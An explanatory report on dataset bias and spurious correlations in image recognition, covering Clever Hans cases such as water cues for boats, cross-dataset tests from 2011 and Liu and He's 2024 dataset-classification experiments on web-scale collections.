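# Dataset Bias in Computer Vision and the Spurious Correlations Models Learn from It

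## Dataset bias and spurious correlation: what the terms mean

Computer vision is the branch of computer science concerned with programs that interpret images, such as by naming the object in a photograph, finding the pedestrians in a street or describing a picture in words. Nearly all of these programs learn from a dataset, a large collection of example images, usually with a label or caption for each. A computer adjusts the program until its answers match the labels. No dataset covers everything people see, and each samples the visual world differently, so a program can learn the quirks of its sample along with the task.

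Dataset bias is a systematic difference between the images or labels in a dataset and those in the visual world or other dataset it should represent. A spurious correlation is an association between a cue and a label that holds in the training data but can fail elsewhere because the cue is not part of what the label means. Water in photographs of boats is one such cue. Researchers often conflate the two. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) cites several papers that call spurious correlations "dataset biases". The distinction matters because evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

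### Models, test sets and benchmarks

In machine learning, a model is a program with many adjustable numbers, and training sets those numbers. Most current vision models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple arithmetic units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes the result on. Every layer turns the image into a new list of numbers, which researchers call features. Some features track edges or textures, while others track whole objects.

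Many models choose from a fixed list of labels, but some work with free text. CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI introduced in 2021, pairs an image network with a text network. Training makes an image's features more similar to those of its own caption and less similar to those of other captions. To classify a photograph with CLIP, a user compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a boat" and takes the closest match. A multimodal model is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that also accepts images and answers in text.

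A high score on the training images proves little, since a model can memorise them. Practitioners therefore split a dataset into a training set, which they use to fit the model, and a test set, which they use only to check it. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, repeats advice from 1973 that the test set should ideally stay in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. A benchmark standardises this procedure so that teams can compare results. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists its parts as a prediction problem, a standard dataset with a fixed split, a scoring metric and a public leaderboard.

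The split is normally random, so the training and test sets have similar patterns, including unwanted ones. If 95% of the boats in a collection float on visible water, about 95% of the boats in its test set will too. Testing will detect a model that has memorised individual training pictures, because the test set doesn't contain them, but not a model that relies on a pattern found in both sets.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, built a toy case of this. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit those images equally well: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). The network did very well on new images with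 the same arrangement, but its performance fell to random guessing when the researchers moved the objects, so it had learned position. The original test could not have revealed this, since all three rules give the right answers on it.

### Four kinds of dataset bias

*Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) named four sources of bias in image datasets, and researchers still use those terms.

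Selection bias comes from the choice of which images to collect. A team that collects mostly street scenes will have many cars and few cows, and collecting more images in the same way won't correct the imbalance.

Capture bias comes from how photographers take pictures. For example, an image search for "mug" returned mugs that almost all had the handle on the right. In *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias*, Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues (2015) include the camera and lighting in capture bias, along with the point of view. Capture bias is not sharply separate from selection bias. The search engine's ranking affects which mug photographs appear, so it may partly explain why the handles were on the right.

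Label bias comes from the way people assign categories. If one annotator writes "grass" where another writes "lawn", a model trained on the first annotator's labels will appear to make errors when tested on the second's, even though it has recognised the same thing.

Negative-set bias is harder to notice because it lies in the images that don't contain the target object. To learn "boat", a model also needs pictures without boats, which represent the rest of the world. If these show only living rooms and city streets, the training data includes no rivers without boats, and the model isn't penalised for labelling every river as a boat.

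None of these biases can be measured directly against the real visual world, because any photographs taken for the comparison would form another dataset with its own biases. This is why the second half of the definition includes "or of another dataset". In practice, researchers compare datasets with one another, but they cannot tell from a difference alone which dataset is closer to the real world.

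### What makes a correlation spurious

In statistics, "spurious" has a fairly settled meaning. A correlation is spurious if neither quantity causes the other and the link comes from chance or a third factor. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of tides and bright nights. The phase of the moon drives both, so the correlation is technically spurious, yet a program that predicted tides from the brightness of the night might do reasonably well.

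Machine-learning researchers rarely use "spurious" to mean non-causal. Bell and Wang read 287 papers on spurious correlations and recorded the objections to them in each. The most common objection, found in 126 papers (44%), was that the correlations do not carry over to new data. Another, found in 104 (36%), was that the cue is irrelevant to the task. Only 12 papers (4%) cited causality. A paper could count under several headings. The definition used here combines the first two objections: the cue is not part of what the label means, so the association can fail elsewhere.

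Both halves of that definition depend on a human decision. Whether a cue belongs to the meaning of a label depends on the task. Steinmann and colleagues use photographs of land birds and water birds, where the background is a spurious cue if the task is to classify the bird by its own characteristics. If the task were to classify the birds by habitat, the background would be the relevant evidence and the plumage would be a distraction. Someone also has to decide what counts as "elsewhere". Bell and Wang complain that authors rarely say which new data they mean, and they point out that no correlation holds in every conceivable collection of images, so on the loosest reading all correlations are spurious. Their objection is a fair reason to state the task and the test conditions, but hardly a reason to drop the term.

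A narrower dispute is about how strongly a spurious cue can be associated with a label. *The Clever Hans Mirage*, a survey by Wenqian Ye and colleagues (2024), defines a spurious attribute as one that does not predict the label and that occurs with more than one label. Steinmann and colleagues reply that a cue can match a label perfectly and still be spurious, and their argument is stronger. If every boat in a dataset were on water and no other picture showed water, "boat" would still not mean "water," and training would do even less to make the model learn anything else.

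Under this definition, dataset bias and spurious correlation can each occur without the other. Suppose one collection of harbour photographs was taken at noon and another at dusk, and both include pictures with and without boats. A program could easily tell which collection a picture came from, but the light is unrelated to the label "boat" within either collection, so neither contains a misleading cue. A single dataset can also contain a misleading cue regardless of how it compares with other datasets, even if it represents the world accurately. Steinmann and colleagues distinguish correlations introduced by sampling, such as a photographer's signature that happens to appear only on pictures of water birds, from correlations that already exist in the world. Boats are usually on water, so a perfectly representative sample of boat photographs would still contain water as a cue.

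Social bias is a separate concept that concerns unequal or stereotyped treatment of people, for instance by gender or race. *REVISE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a tool for inspecting image datasets, examines the portrayal of people separately from the size, context and diversity of objects. Liu and He (2024) remark in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* that a collection of indoor furniture is mostly free of social bias yet extremely unrepresentative of the world. Similarly, a photographer's signature can be a spurious cue without treating anyone unfairly.

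A spurious correlation is a property of data. In this report, a model "inherits" a spurious correlation when it relies on one that is present in its training data. Others call this a shortcut, or Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading its questioners' faces. Inheritance is common but not inevitable. Training provides images and labels but no explanation of what makes something a boat, so a model can learn any rule that produces the right labels. The spurious cue is often easier to learn or less noisy than the proper one, and the model then tends to rely on it.

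### The boat example

A dataset might contain 1,000 photographs of boats, 950 of which show water, and 1,000 photographs of other things, 100 of which show water. A rule that labels a photograph "boat" if it shows water and "not boat" otherwise would be right for 92.5% of a test set with the same proportions.

| | Water in the picture | No water in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Boats | 950, all correct | 50, all wrong |
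| Other things | 100, all wrong | 900, all correct |

The rule gets 950 + 900 = 1,850 of the 2,000 pictures right, or 92.5%, which makes it look like a competent boat detector. Suppose another model recognises hulls and masts, ignores the water, and is right on 90% of every kind of picture. A leaderboard would rank that model below the rule, even though the rule uses no information about the boats themselves.

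If we then change the test set so that half of the boat pictures and half of the other pictures show water, the water rule gets 500 boats and 500 other pictures right, which is 50%, the same as tossing a coin. The hull model still scores 90%.

A fall from 92.5% to 50% strongly suggests that a model has learned the water rule, but the score could also have dropped because the new photographs are blurrier or the boats in them smaller. The four cells of the table are more informative than the overall score. A model that follows the water rule fails on boats without water and on water without boats, and succeeds on the rest, whereas blur would spread the errors over all four cells. A model that mixes both cues, which is probably the usual case, will have an error pattern between these two. An even better test changes only the cue, for example by replacing the water in a photograph of a boat with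 gravel and checking whether the model's answer changes.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of a network's features and is trained while the network's own weights stay frozen. If a probe can detect water from the features, they contain information about water, but this does not establish that the network uses that information to identify boats.

*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) describes a real case close to the invented example. It compared two models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 20 object categories. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older method that summarises the statistics of small image patches and feeds the summary to a simple classifier. The two scored similarly on boats, with an average precision of 77.20% for the network and 70.88% for the older model. (Average precision is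 higher when a model ranks pictures that contain the object above those that do not.) The researchers then split each model's output score into contributions from individual pixels and drew these as a heatmap. The network's contributions lay mostly on the boat, while the older model's lay mostly on the water below it. The paper concluded that test error was "a superficial predictor of model quality in this case".

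A heatmap is still an interpretation of the model's arithmetic, so it helps to test the model directly as well. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), largely the same team, gave both models a picture of a shipwreck on land. In the older model, the picture counted strongly against "boat" and was classified as "aeroplane", while in the network the outline of the wreck still counted towards "boat". A single picture illustrates the failure but doesn't show how often it would occur.

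Their evidence on horses is firmer. About a fifth of the horse photographs in the benchmark had a copyright mark near the bottom, which nobody had noticed when the benchmark was set up. The researchers tested the mark's effect by changing only the mark. When they erased it from a horse picture, the older model no longer recognised a horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the model classified the picture as a horse.

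The network's answer did not change when the mark was removed from the horse picture. However, the two models differed in their training data. The network was trained first on ImageNet, a much larger collection, and then on the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC, while the older model had only the 2007 images. The network also relied on spurious cues. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped its heatmaps by computer and found that for aeroplanes it relied partly on the padding, the strips added to make a picture square as the network requires. On aeroplane pictures these strips were mostly plain blue sky. Inspection of the heatmaps by eye had missed this, and Bach and colleagues had concluded in 2015 that the network classifies pictures by the object and ignores the context. Using a different padding method strongly affected the network's output.

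## The 2011 experiment: telling datasets apart and testing across them

Researchers built many of the early image datasets to correct older ones, a sequence that Torralba and Efros traced. COIL-100 showed a hundred household objects on a black background, and professional collections such as Corel brought in busier pictures. Caltech-101 replaced professional photographs with pictures of 101 kinds of object gathered through Google. MSRC and LabelMe were meant to show whole scenes with many objects instead of one object in the middle. Very large collections from the internet followed, including ImageNet and SUN09. If these corrections had brought the datasets closer to the same visual world, it should have been hard to tell which dataset a picture came from.

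### Name That Dataset

Torralba and Efros turned that expectation into a game in which the player sees three images from each of 12 datasets and matches each trio to its source. Most people in their laboratories got more than 75% right, but they had an advantage because they worked with such images and the game used the pictures that a computer had found most distinctive. Professor Lana Lazebnik won with a perfect score at the 2011 conference where Torralba and Efros presented the work.

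For the computer's version, the researchers trained a linear classifier on 1,000 random images from each dataset to identify which dataset an image came from. The features, designed by hand without a neural network, included a 32-by-32-pixel thumbnail in grey or colour, a description of the scene's rough layout called gist, and a count of small edge patterns. The researchers tested the classifier on 300 unseen images from each dataset and repeated the test 20 times. The best features gave 39% accuracy, compared with about 8% for guessing among the twelve datasets. Accuracy was still rising as they added training images, so even these simple features could probably have done better than 39%.

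The classifier predictably confused Caltech-101 with Caltech-256, a later dataset of the same kind. It also tended to confuse datasets of whole scenes with one another, and likewise datasets of single objects. Much of the difference between datasets came from what each team chose to collect. One team wanted city streets and another wanted countryside, and some used professional photographs while others used holiday snaps.

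To set those differences aside, the researchers cropped the cars out of images from five datasets and ran the test again. The classifier still identified the right dataset for 61% of the cars, against 20% by chance. Caltech-101 had mostly side views, ImageNet had a lot of racing cars, PASCAL showed cars from unusual angles, and LabelMe cars were often partly hidden by small objects. So the typical car differed between datasets, as did the scenery around it.

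### How average precision works

The remaining experiments test how well a model finds cars or people through two tasks, classification and detection. Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, in their retrospective on the PASCAL VOC challenge, describe classification as answering "is there a car in the image?" and detection as answering "where are the cars in the image (if any)?". In that challenge, a detector draws a box around each car, and the box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover. Torralba and Efros simplified detection by treating each box as a small image that either contains the object or doesn't.

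Both tasks use average precision as the score. The model gives every image a confidence value, and sorting by that value produces a ranked list. Precision at a given place in the list is the share of images down to that place that really contain a car. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at the places where cars turn up. Suppose the list has five images, with cars in first and fourth place. Precision is 1/1 at the first car and 2/4 at the second, so average precision is 75%. With the cars in first and second place it would be 100%. (Versions differ in detail. Until 2009 the PASCAL organisers averaged precision over 11 fixed levels of recall, the share of all cars found so far, and from 2010 they used every point.)

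According to *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, a random ranking's expected score is the share of positives in the test set, not 50%. Torralba and Efros tested classification on 50 images with the object and 1,000 without, so chance is 50/1,050, or about 4.8%. A score of 28% is therefore respectable, while 7% is only slightly better than chance.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

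For the cross-dataset test, Torralba and Efros chose six datasets with labelled cars and people. They trained each classifier on 500 images with the object and 2,000 without it, and each detector on 100 with it and 1,000 without. Both methods were standard at the time. The classifier counted small visual patterns anywhere in the image, and the detector used edge directions inside a window. The table below shows average precision, in percent, for car classification. Rows are training sets, columns are test sets, and bold marks a classifier tested on its own dataset.

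| Trained on | Caltech-101 | MSRC | ImageNet | PASCAL | LabelMe | SUN09 | Mean on other five | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | **96.9** | 42.1 | 33.1 | 19.5 | 31.1 | 7.5 | 26.7 | 73% |
| MSRC | 40.3 | **68.4** | 32.6 | 24.9 | 27.0 | 9.3 | 26.8 | 61% |
| ImageNet | 52.3 | 42.7 | **57.4** | 36.0 | 29.6 | 11.4 | 34.4 | 40% |
| PASCAL | 44.2 | 39.4 | 43.9 | **35.2** | 25.5 | 10.1 | 32.6 | 7% |
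| LabelMe | 43.6 | 24.5 | 22.9 | 16.7 | **34.0** | 14.7 | 24.5 | 28% |
| SUN09 | 16.9 | 21.9 | 14.6 | 16.3 | 29.5 | **28.2** | 19.8 | 30% |

The six bold scores average 53.4%. The average on other datasets is 27.5%, a relative drop of 48%. Torralba and Efros note that a drop of this size would turn the top method in the PASCAL competition into one of the worst.

The Caltech-101 classifier has the largest drop. It is almost perfect on its own dataset's test images, but its score falls by an average of 73% on the other datasets, and on SUN09 it scores 7.5%, not far above a random ranking. The PASCAL classifier's score falls by only 7% on average, but that figure is misleading because its low score on SUN09 (10.1%) and high score on Caltech-101 (44.2%) nearly cancel out. A drop measured along a row depends both on how well the training images prepare a model for other datasets and on how hard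 those datasets are.

Comparing scores within a column avoids this problem because the test images stay the same. On the SUN09 test, the classifier trained on SUN09 scored 28.2%, and the other five averaged 10.6%. On the PASCAL test, training on ImageNet worked slightly better than training on PASCAL itself (36.0% against 35.2%), while training on SUN09 gave 16.3%. Of the 30 cross-dataset scores, only that ImageNet score was higher than the score of the classifier trained on the same dataset as the test.

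Reading the table by column also explains an odd result for people. The classifier trained on PASCAL scored 20.7% on its own test set and averaged 27.1% on the others, a gain that the paper lists as a drop of −31%. The ImageNet classifier also scored 20.7% on its own test set but averaged 33.9% on the others, listed as a drop of −63%. The averages are higher because people in Caltech-101 and MSRC are easy to find, not because training on PASCAL or ImageNet prepared the classifiers better for other datasets than for their own. The ImageNet classifier scored 76.7% on Caltech-101 and 61.0% on MSRC, but between 8.9% and 11.8% on the other three datasets. Without Caltech-101 and MSRC as test sets, PASCAL's average on other datasets is 12.2% and ImageNet's is 10.6%, which are ordinary drops of 41% and 49%.

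Detection performance fell somewhat less. Average precision for cars fell from 72.4% to 44.8%, a drop of 38% (the paper prints 48%, apparently by mistake), and for people from 71.1% to 45.6%, a drop of 36%. A detector classifies each window using only what is inside it, so the surrounding scenery can't explain much of this loss. Either the objects or the windows without objects must have looked different across datasets.

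### Pictures without the object

Torralba and Efros ran a separate experiment to test for negative-set bias, which is bias in the windows without objects (the negatives). They trained a detector on each dataset and tested it twice on cars from that dataset, first with the dataset's own negatives and then with negatives drawn from all six datasets together. Both tests used the same number of negatives so that chance performance stayed the same.

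Car detection fell from 67.6% to 53.8% on SUN09, from 62.4% to 51.3% on LabelMe and from 56.3% to 47.1% on PASCAL. These are relative drops of 16 to 20%, and those for people were 15 to 22%. The cars had not changed, so the detectors must have been mistaking unfamiliar things for cars. ImageNet showed no drop, and its score for cars rose slightly, from 60.5% to 65.2%, which the researchers attributed to the large variety of its negatives. Caltech-101 didn't change and MSRC lost 6 or 7%, but the researchers considered both datasets too easy for these results to mean much.

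This experiment can show that one dataset's "not a car" examples are narrower than another's, but not whether a dataset has enough negatives to rule out a cue such as the water under boats. Torralba and Efros raised that second question but left it for later work, since answering it would take a huge number of labelled negatives.

### What a picture from another dataset is worth

Someone who wants a better car detector for PASCAL might add cars from LabelMe to the training set. Torralba and Efros worked out an exchange rate for this. Let AP_ij(n) be the average precision of a detector trained on n examples from dataset i and tested on dataset j. The value α of one example from i, on the test of j, is the number that satisfies

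AP_jj(n) = AP_ij(n/α)

Training on n examples from the home dataset works as well as training on n/α examples from the other one. For LabelMe cars on the PASCAL test, α was 0.26, so it takes about 385 LabelMe cars to match 100 PASCAL cars.

Detectors need much more data to improve even modestly. Average precision rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of examples, and a gain of perhaps 10 points takes about ten times as many. PASCAL had 1,250 cars available for training. Ten times that is 12,500 PASCAL cars, equivalent to about 48,000 LabelMe cars (12,500/0.26), which the paper rounds up to 50,000.

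The rate depends on the direction of the exchange. A PASCAL car was worth 0.88 of an ImageNet car on the ImageNet test, but an ImageNet car was worth only 0.40 of a PASCAL car on the PASCAL test. On the Caltech-101 test, cars from the other datasets were worth nothing. Every value between two different datasets was below 1. The formula allows higher values, since a more varied dataset could in principle improve a detector more per picture than the home dataset does.

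The researchers estimated α by sliding one learning curve along a logarithmic axis until it lay on top of the other. Using a single α is a simplification because it assumes that the two curves have the same shape, so the exact figures are less reliable than the general pattern. Torralba and Efros judged existing datasets to be "better than nothing, but not by much" for training algorithms to use in the real world.

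### Biased datasets or weak algorithms

Torralba and Efros considered whether the algorithms were to blame for all of this. People grow up in a limited environment with local biases and still recognise a car in a foreign city, so perhaps the methods of 2011 learned accidental features of each dataset where a better method would have learned what a car is. They replied that no reasonable algorithm can make up for a sufficiently narrow dataset. If every "car" in the training data is a racing car seen from behind, a model has no grounds for calling a family saloon seen from the side a car.

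The table supports the reply. On the PASCAL test, the same algorithm scored 36.0% after training on ImageNet and 16.3% after training on the same number of images from SUN09, so the difference came from the data. But this doesn't tell us how much of the overall fall from 53.4% to 27.5% a better algorithm could have prevented. Finding out required repeating the comparison with better features.

Success at naming the dataset proves that the images differ systematically, which is enough to establish dataset bias, but it doesn't prove that the difference matters for recognition. Tommasi and colleagues point out that the datasets also cover different categories, so the score mixes differences in how the pictures look with differences in what they show. The score also gives little idea of how well a car model trained on one dataset will work on another, which testing across datasets measures directly.

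The cross-dataset test measures that directly, but it doesn't identify the cause of a drop in score. In one example from the paper, a classifier trained on MSRC cars found cars in MSRC but in none of the other five datasets. It might have relied on a spurious cue such as the background. It might equally have learned the shapes of MSRC cars correctly but never seen any other kind, so that its idea of a car was too narrow, as in the racing-car case. Either problem would lower the score on other datasets.

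Torralba and Efros thought that Caltech-101 "should have been retired long ago", and they advised anyone building a dataset to run these tests before releasing it. To reduce selection bias, they suggested using several search engines in several countries or, better, starting from a large unlabelled collection and paying a crowd to label it. Flipping images left to right would keep mug handles from all pointing the same way, but it would also reverse any text. For negatives, they suggested borrowing from other datasets, or running existing algorithms over a large unlabelled collection to find the pictures they misclassify. They acknowledged that the second method biases the finished dataset against those algorithms.

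### Separating shared weights from dataset-specific ones

Simply pooling the datasets doesn't solve the problem. Khosla, Zhou and colleagues, including Torralba and Efros, trained a linear car classifier on PASCAL, LabelMe, Caltech-101 and SUN09 together (*Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias*, 2012). This classifier averaged 69.9% over the four test sets, while four separate classifiers, each trained and tested on one dataset, averaged 74.3%. On PASCAL, the extra data lowered the score from 65.0% to 59.0%.

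Their remedy was to split the classifier's weights into a shared part and a part for each dataset:

w_i = w_vw + Δ_i

Here w_vw is a list of weights for the "visual world" that all the datasets sample, Δ_i is a correction for dataset i, and their sum w_i is the classifier for that dataset. Training penalises w_vw for mistakes on images from any dataset, and w_i only for mistakes on images from dataset i. A further penalty, whose strength λ the researchers choose, keeps the corrections small. A very large λ shrinks the corrections to zero and gives an ordinary pooled classifier, while a λ of zero leaves them unconstrained and gives each dataset its own independent classifier. For a new dataset, the classifier is w_vw alone, without a correction.

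On the four car test sets, the shared weights averaged 70.9%, one point better than the pooled classifier. A fairer test holds out one dataset and trains on the other three. Across five kinds of object (birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people), the shared weights raised average precision on the unseen dataset by 2.8% for classification and 0.7% for detection. The gains are real, since the shared weights did better in 24 of the paper's 25 classification comparisons, but they are small compared with the drops in the 2011 table.

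Khosla and colleagues also used the corrections to play Name That Dataset, though the corrections had not been trained for that task. On car pictures, each dataset's correction was better than any other at ranking that dataset's images above the rest, with average precision from 37.3% for LabelMe to 73.1% for Caltech-101, where chance is 25%. The corrections worked less well on pictures of people. On SUN09's, LabelMe's correction scored slightly higher than SUN09's own (33.0% against 31.4%).

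The researchers also drew heatmaps of the image regions that counted most. For cars, the SUN09 correction gave weight to the sky, because many of that dataset's cars are on open highways, and the LabelMe correction gave weight to streets and buildings. The SUN09 car classifier adds its correction to the shared weights, so some of its evidence for "car" was apparently sky, which is closer to a spurious cue than anything in the 2011 tables.

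The method can move a cue into the corrections only if the cue's usefulness differs between datasets. If boats float on water in all four datasets, water helps identify boats in each of them, so training is likely to leave that cue in the shared weights.

### Whether neural-network features removed the problem

Better features were available by 2013. *DeCAF*, published that year, describes a neural network trained on ImageNet whose internal features other researchers could use with a simple classifier. One of its tests used the Office dataset, which contains product pictures from Amazon and pictures taken in an office with a webcam or a good digital camera. A classifier trained on the digital-camera pictures and tested on the webcam pictures scored 38.8% with an older hand-designed feature and 91.5% with the network's features. When the classifier was trained on the Amazon pictures instead,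 the scores on the same test were 11.1% and 52.2%.

The paper concluded that the features had "removed some of the domain bias" between the two cameras, but a change of camera in an office is a mild test. The gap from Amazon to webcam had narrowed but not closed, since a classifier trained on a small number of labelled webcam pictures still did better, reaching 78.3%. *One-Shot Adaptation of Supervised Deep Convolutional Models* (2013) similarly found that a network trained on a large dataset "reduces, but does not remove, dataset bias".

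Tommasi and colleagues tested the DeCAF features on a broader range of datasets. They began with Name That Dataset, using 12 datasets that only partly overlapped with those of 2011, and found that the network features made the datasets easier to tell apart than the hand-designed ones did. The same happened when they used only 40 categories shared by four datasets, with equal numbers of pictures per category, so the mix of subjects was not the reason. For instance, the network features better separated Caltech-256, with its white backgrounds and standard poses, from the less stereotyped pictures in ImageNet. The network features describe images in more detail, and this evidently includes more detail about which dataset an image came from.

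Their cross-dataset results show that the naming test predicts little about how well a classifier trained on one dataset will work on another. ETH80, which has laboratory pictures of toys, and MSRCORID, which has pictures of real objects, are almost never confused in the naming test. Yet a car classifier trained on the toys with network features scored 93.5% on the real cars, up from about 25% with the older features, and one trained on the real cars scored 95.8% on the toys. A classifier trained on toy cows, however, scored 91.9% on other toy cows but only 4.1% on MSRCORID's cows, with chance at about 1.8%.

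The choice of negatives explained part of the drop in performance when classifiers were tested on cows from other datasets. When the researchers kept the test negatives from the training dataset and took only the cows from elsewhere, the drop for a classifier trained on MSRCORID halved, from 76% to 38.5%. For one trained on toy cows, the drop only went from 93.9% to 93.2%, so the cows themselves were the problem there. Labels also caused errors. A classifier trained on Caltech-256 sometimes answered "people" for ImageNet pictures labelled "umbrella" or "laptop", and those pictures often did contain people.

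Whether the network features reduced the bias overall depends partly on how one measures it. Tommasi and colleagues object to the percentage drop because it ignores the starting point: losing 75% of a perfect score is not the same as losing 75% of a poor one. They propose a cross-dataset measure instead,

CD = 1 / (1 + e^(−(own − others)/100))

where "own" is the score on the training dataset's test images, "others" is the average elsewhere, and values above 0.5 indicate bias. For a classifier of 40 categories trained on Caltech-256, moving to network features lowered the percentage drop from 51.5% to 47.9% but raised CD from 0.53 to 0.58.

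CD also has a weakness: it only puts the gap in points through a curve, and even the largest possible gap, 100 points, gives 0.73. Neither measure shows the most useful result, that average accuracy on the other two datasets tripled, from about 12% to about 38%. The new features greatly improved accuracy on every dataset, and most of all on the dataset used for training. Part of the improvement may have come from the network having learned the features from ImageNet, which was one of the two test datasets.

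Tommasi and colleagues then repeated the method of Khosla and colleagues on cars, cows, dogs and chairs. It usually beat a classifier trained on the pooled datasets when both used hand-designed features, as in 2012, but usually did worse when both used the network features. Tommasi and colleagues suspect that very detailed features leave the datasets with less in common for the shared weights to capture.

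A cruder technique worked better. They trained a classifier on pictures from the Bing search engine, used it to label the pictures in Caltech-256 or SUN, added the ones it was most confident about to the training set, and repeated this ten times. Accuracy rose consistently, and it rose most when there were few Bing pictures to start with. But the technique needs unlabelled pictures from the dataset the model will be tested on, so it can adapt a model to a known dataset but not to one that hasn't been collected yet.

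## The 2024 repetition on web-scale datasets

Most of the datasets in the 2011 tests defined a task, such as recognising 20 kinds of object. After DeCAF and similar work showed that features learned from ImageNet help with other tasks, it became normal to train a network on one huge general collection (pre-training) and then adapt it to a specific task. Teams began to build collections purely for pre-training, and many of these have no test set.

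Web-scale datasets ought to be less biased than a benchmark of a hundred object categories, but networks have also become better at finding whatever bias remains. Liu and He, two researchers at Meta, repeated Name That Dataset in 2024 to see the combined effect of these changes. They chose datasets that should make the game hard. Each had to be large, because a small collection may cover few subjects. It had to be general, because a collection of flowers is easy to tell from one of city streets. It also had to have been made or used for pre-training, because researchers already accept that benchmarks are biased.

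### Where the pictures come from

YFCC is a collection of 99.2 million photographs and some videos that people uploaded to the photo-sharing site Flickr between 2004 and 2014 under Creative Commons licences. Thomee, Elizalde and colleagues (2015), in *YFCC100M*, left out anything users had marked as a screenshot and included as many pictures with a recorded location as they could. They compared the result with 100 million other public Flickr items and found that the frequencies of subjects, cameras, dates and countries differed by only 0.02% on average. So YFCC represents Flickr well, but Flickr is a site for people who like taking photographs. Digital single-lens reflex models make up 22 of the 25 most common cameras in the collection, and the other three are iPhones. Automatic classifiers tagged 44.3 million of the photographs as outdoor and 14.0 million as indoor.

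CC stands for Conceptual Captions. The version used here has 12 million images, which Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues collected from the web for *Conceptual 12M* (2021). Each image comes with its alt-text, the description a web page supplies in case the image can't be displayed. The team kept only JPEG files larger than 400 pixels whose long side was at most 2.5 times the short side. The alt-text had to include a noun and a determiner such as "the", and overlap with the labels that Google's image-recognition service gave the image.

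LAION and DataComp both start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and filter it with CLIP. To build LAION, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (*LAION-5B*, 2022) compared CLIP's features for each image and its alt-text, and discarded English pairs with a similarity below 0.28. Filtering by similarity removed about 90% of 50 billion images. The English part, which Liu and He used, has 2.32 billion pairs.

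To build DataComp, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) collected 12.8 billion image-text pairs dating from 2014 to 2022, blurred faces and removed unsafe content. They then applied two filters. One kept the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP similarity. The other sorted the images into 100,000 groups by their CLIP features and kept the groups closest to ImageNet's training images. The dataset consists of the 1.4 billion pairs that passed both filters, so it leans towards ImageNet by design.

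WIT (Srinivasan, Raman and colleagues, *WIT*, 2021) comes from Wikipedia. (OpenAI's private training set for CLIP is a different collection, also abbreviated WIT.) According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), it has 11.5 million distinct images with texts in 108 languages and benefits from checking by Wikipedia's editors. The sixth dataset in the study was the full ImageNet, which has 14 million images from search engines.

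### Telling the datasets apart

Liu and He trained a network on 1 million images from each dataset and tested it on another 10,000 from each. The network was ConvNeXt-Tiny, a 2022 design with 27 million parameters, or adjustable numbers. It received only the images, not their captions, and classified them one at a time.

On YFCC, CC and DataComp together, a combination that Liu and He call YCD, accuracy was 84.7%, where guessing gives 33.3%. This is high enough to say something about all three datasets. If any two of them were samples of the same visual world, no classifier could do better than a coin toss between those two, and even with perfect recognition of the third dataset its accuracy could not exceed 66.7%. Since the network passed that limit, all three differ from one another, and at most one of them can be a faithful sample of what people see. (Whether they differ in what the pictures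 show or in how someone processed the files is another matter.)

The researchers also tried all 20 ways of choosing three datasets from the six. Accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 92.7% and was above 80% for every combination except the four that contain both DataComp and LAION. Accuracy for those four was 62.8% with CC as the third dataset, 68.2% with ImageNet, 71.5% with WIT and 72.1% with YFCC. A network that always recognised the third dataset but guessed between DataComp and LAION would average 66.7%. The actual results are close to that, so the network was evidently not much better than chance at separating DataComp from LAION, though it usually recognised the third dataset.

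That makes sense given how the teams built them. Gadre and colleagues had applied LAION's filter to their own pool and trained CLIP models on equal amounts of data from each source. The models scored 55.3% and 55.7% on ImageNet, so the sources were almost interchangeable. The exceptions help interpret the other 16 results, because they show that the network finds much less difference between web collections when their sources and selection methods are similar.

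Adding more datasets to YCD made the task harder. Accuracy was 79.1% with WIT added, 67.4% with both WIT and LAION added, and 69.2% with all six datasets. Random guessing among six datasets would give 16.7%.

The result hardly depends on the type of network. AlexNet, the 2012 design that started the boom in neural networks for vision, reached 77.8% on YCD, and three later designs scored from 82.4% to 83.8%. Even a ConvNeXt with only 7,000 parameters, a tiny fraction of the usual number, reached 72.4%, so at least some of the differences between the datasets are simple enough for a very small network to learn.

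### Ruling out memorisation

The network scored 84.7% on held-out images, which is evidence that it did more than memorise its training set. Liu and He looked for further evidence by making memorisation harder.

Memorising training images becomes harder when the network trains on more of them for the same length of time, because it sees each one less often. Data augmentation, which randomly crops, distorts or blends together training images, also makes memorisation harder. Both changes raised accuracy on new images. With augmentation, accuracy rose from 43.2% to 72.4% for 10,000 training images per dataset, and from 76.8% to 84.7% for 1 million. If the network had relied on memorised images, its accuracy should have fallen, or at least not improved.

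They also tested the procedure on three "pseudo-datasets" that should be impossible to tell apart, because all three were random samples from YFCC. Without augmentation, the network labelled every training image correctly when each sample had up to 10,000 images, which it can only have done by memorising them. With 100,000 images per sample, or with augmentation at 10,000, training failed. Accuracy on held-out images stayed at chance, about 33%, even when training accuracy was 100%. This rules out the worry that a strong enough network will find a usable difference between any two sets of photographs.

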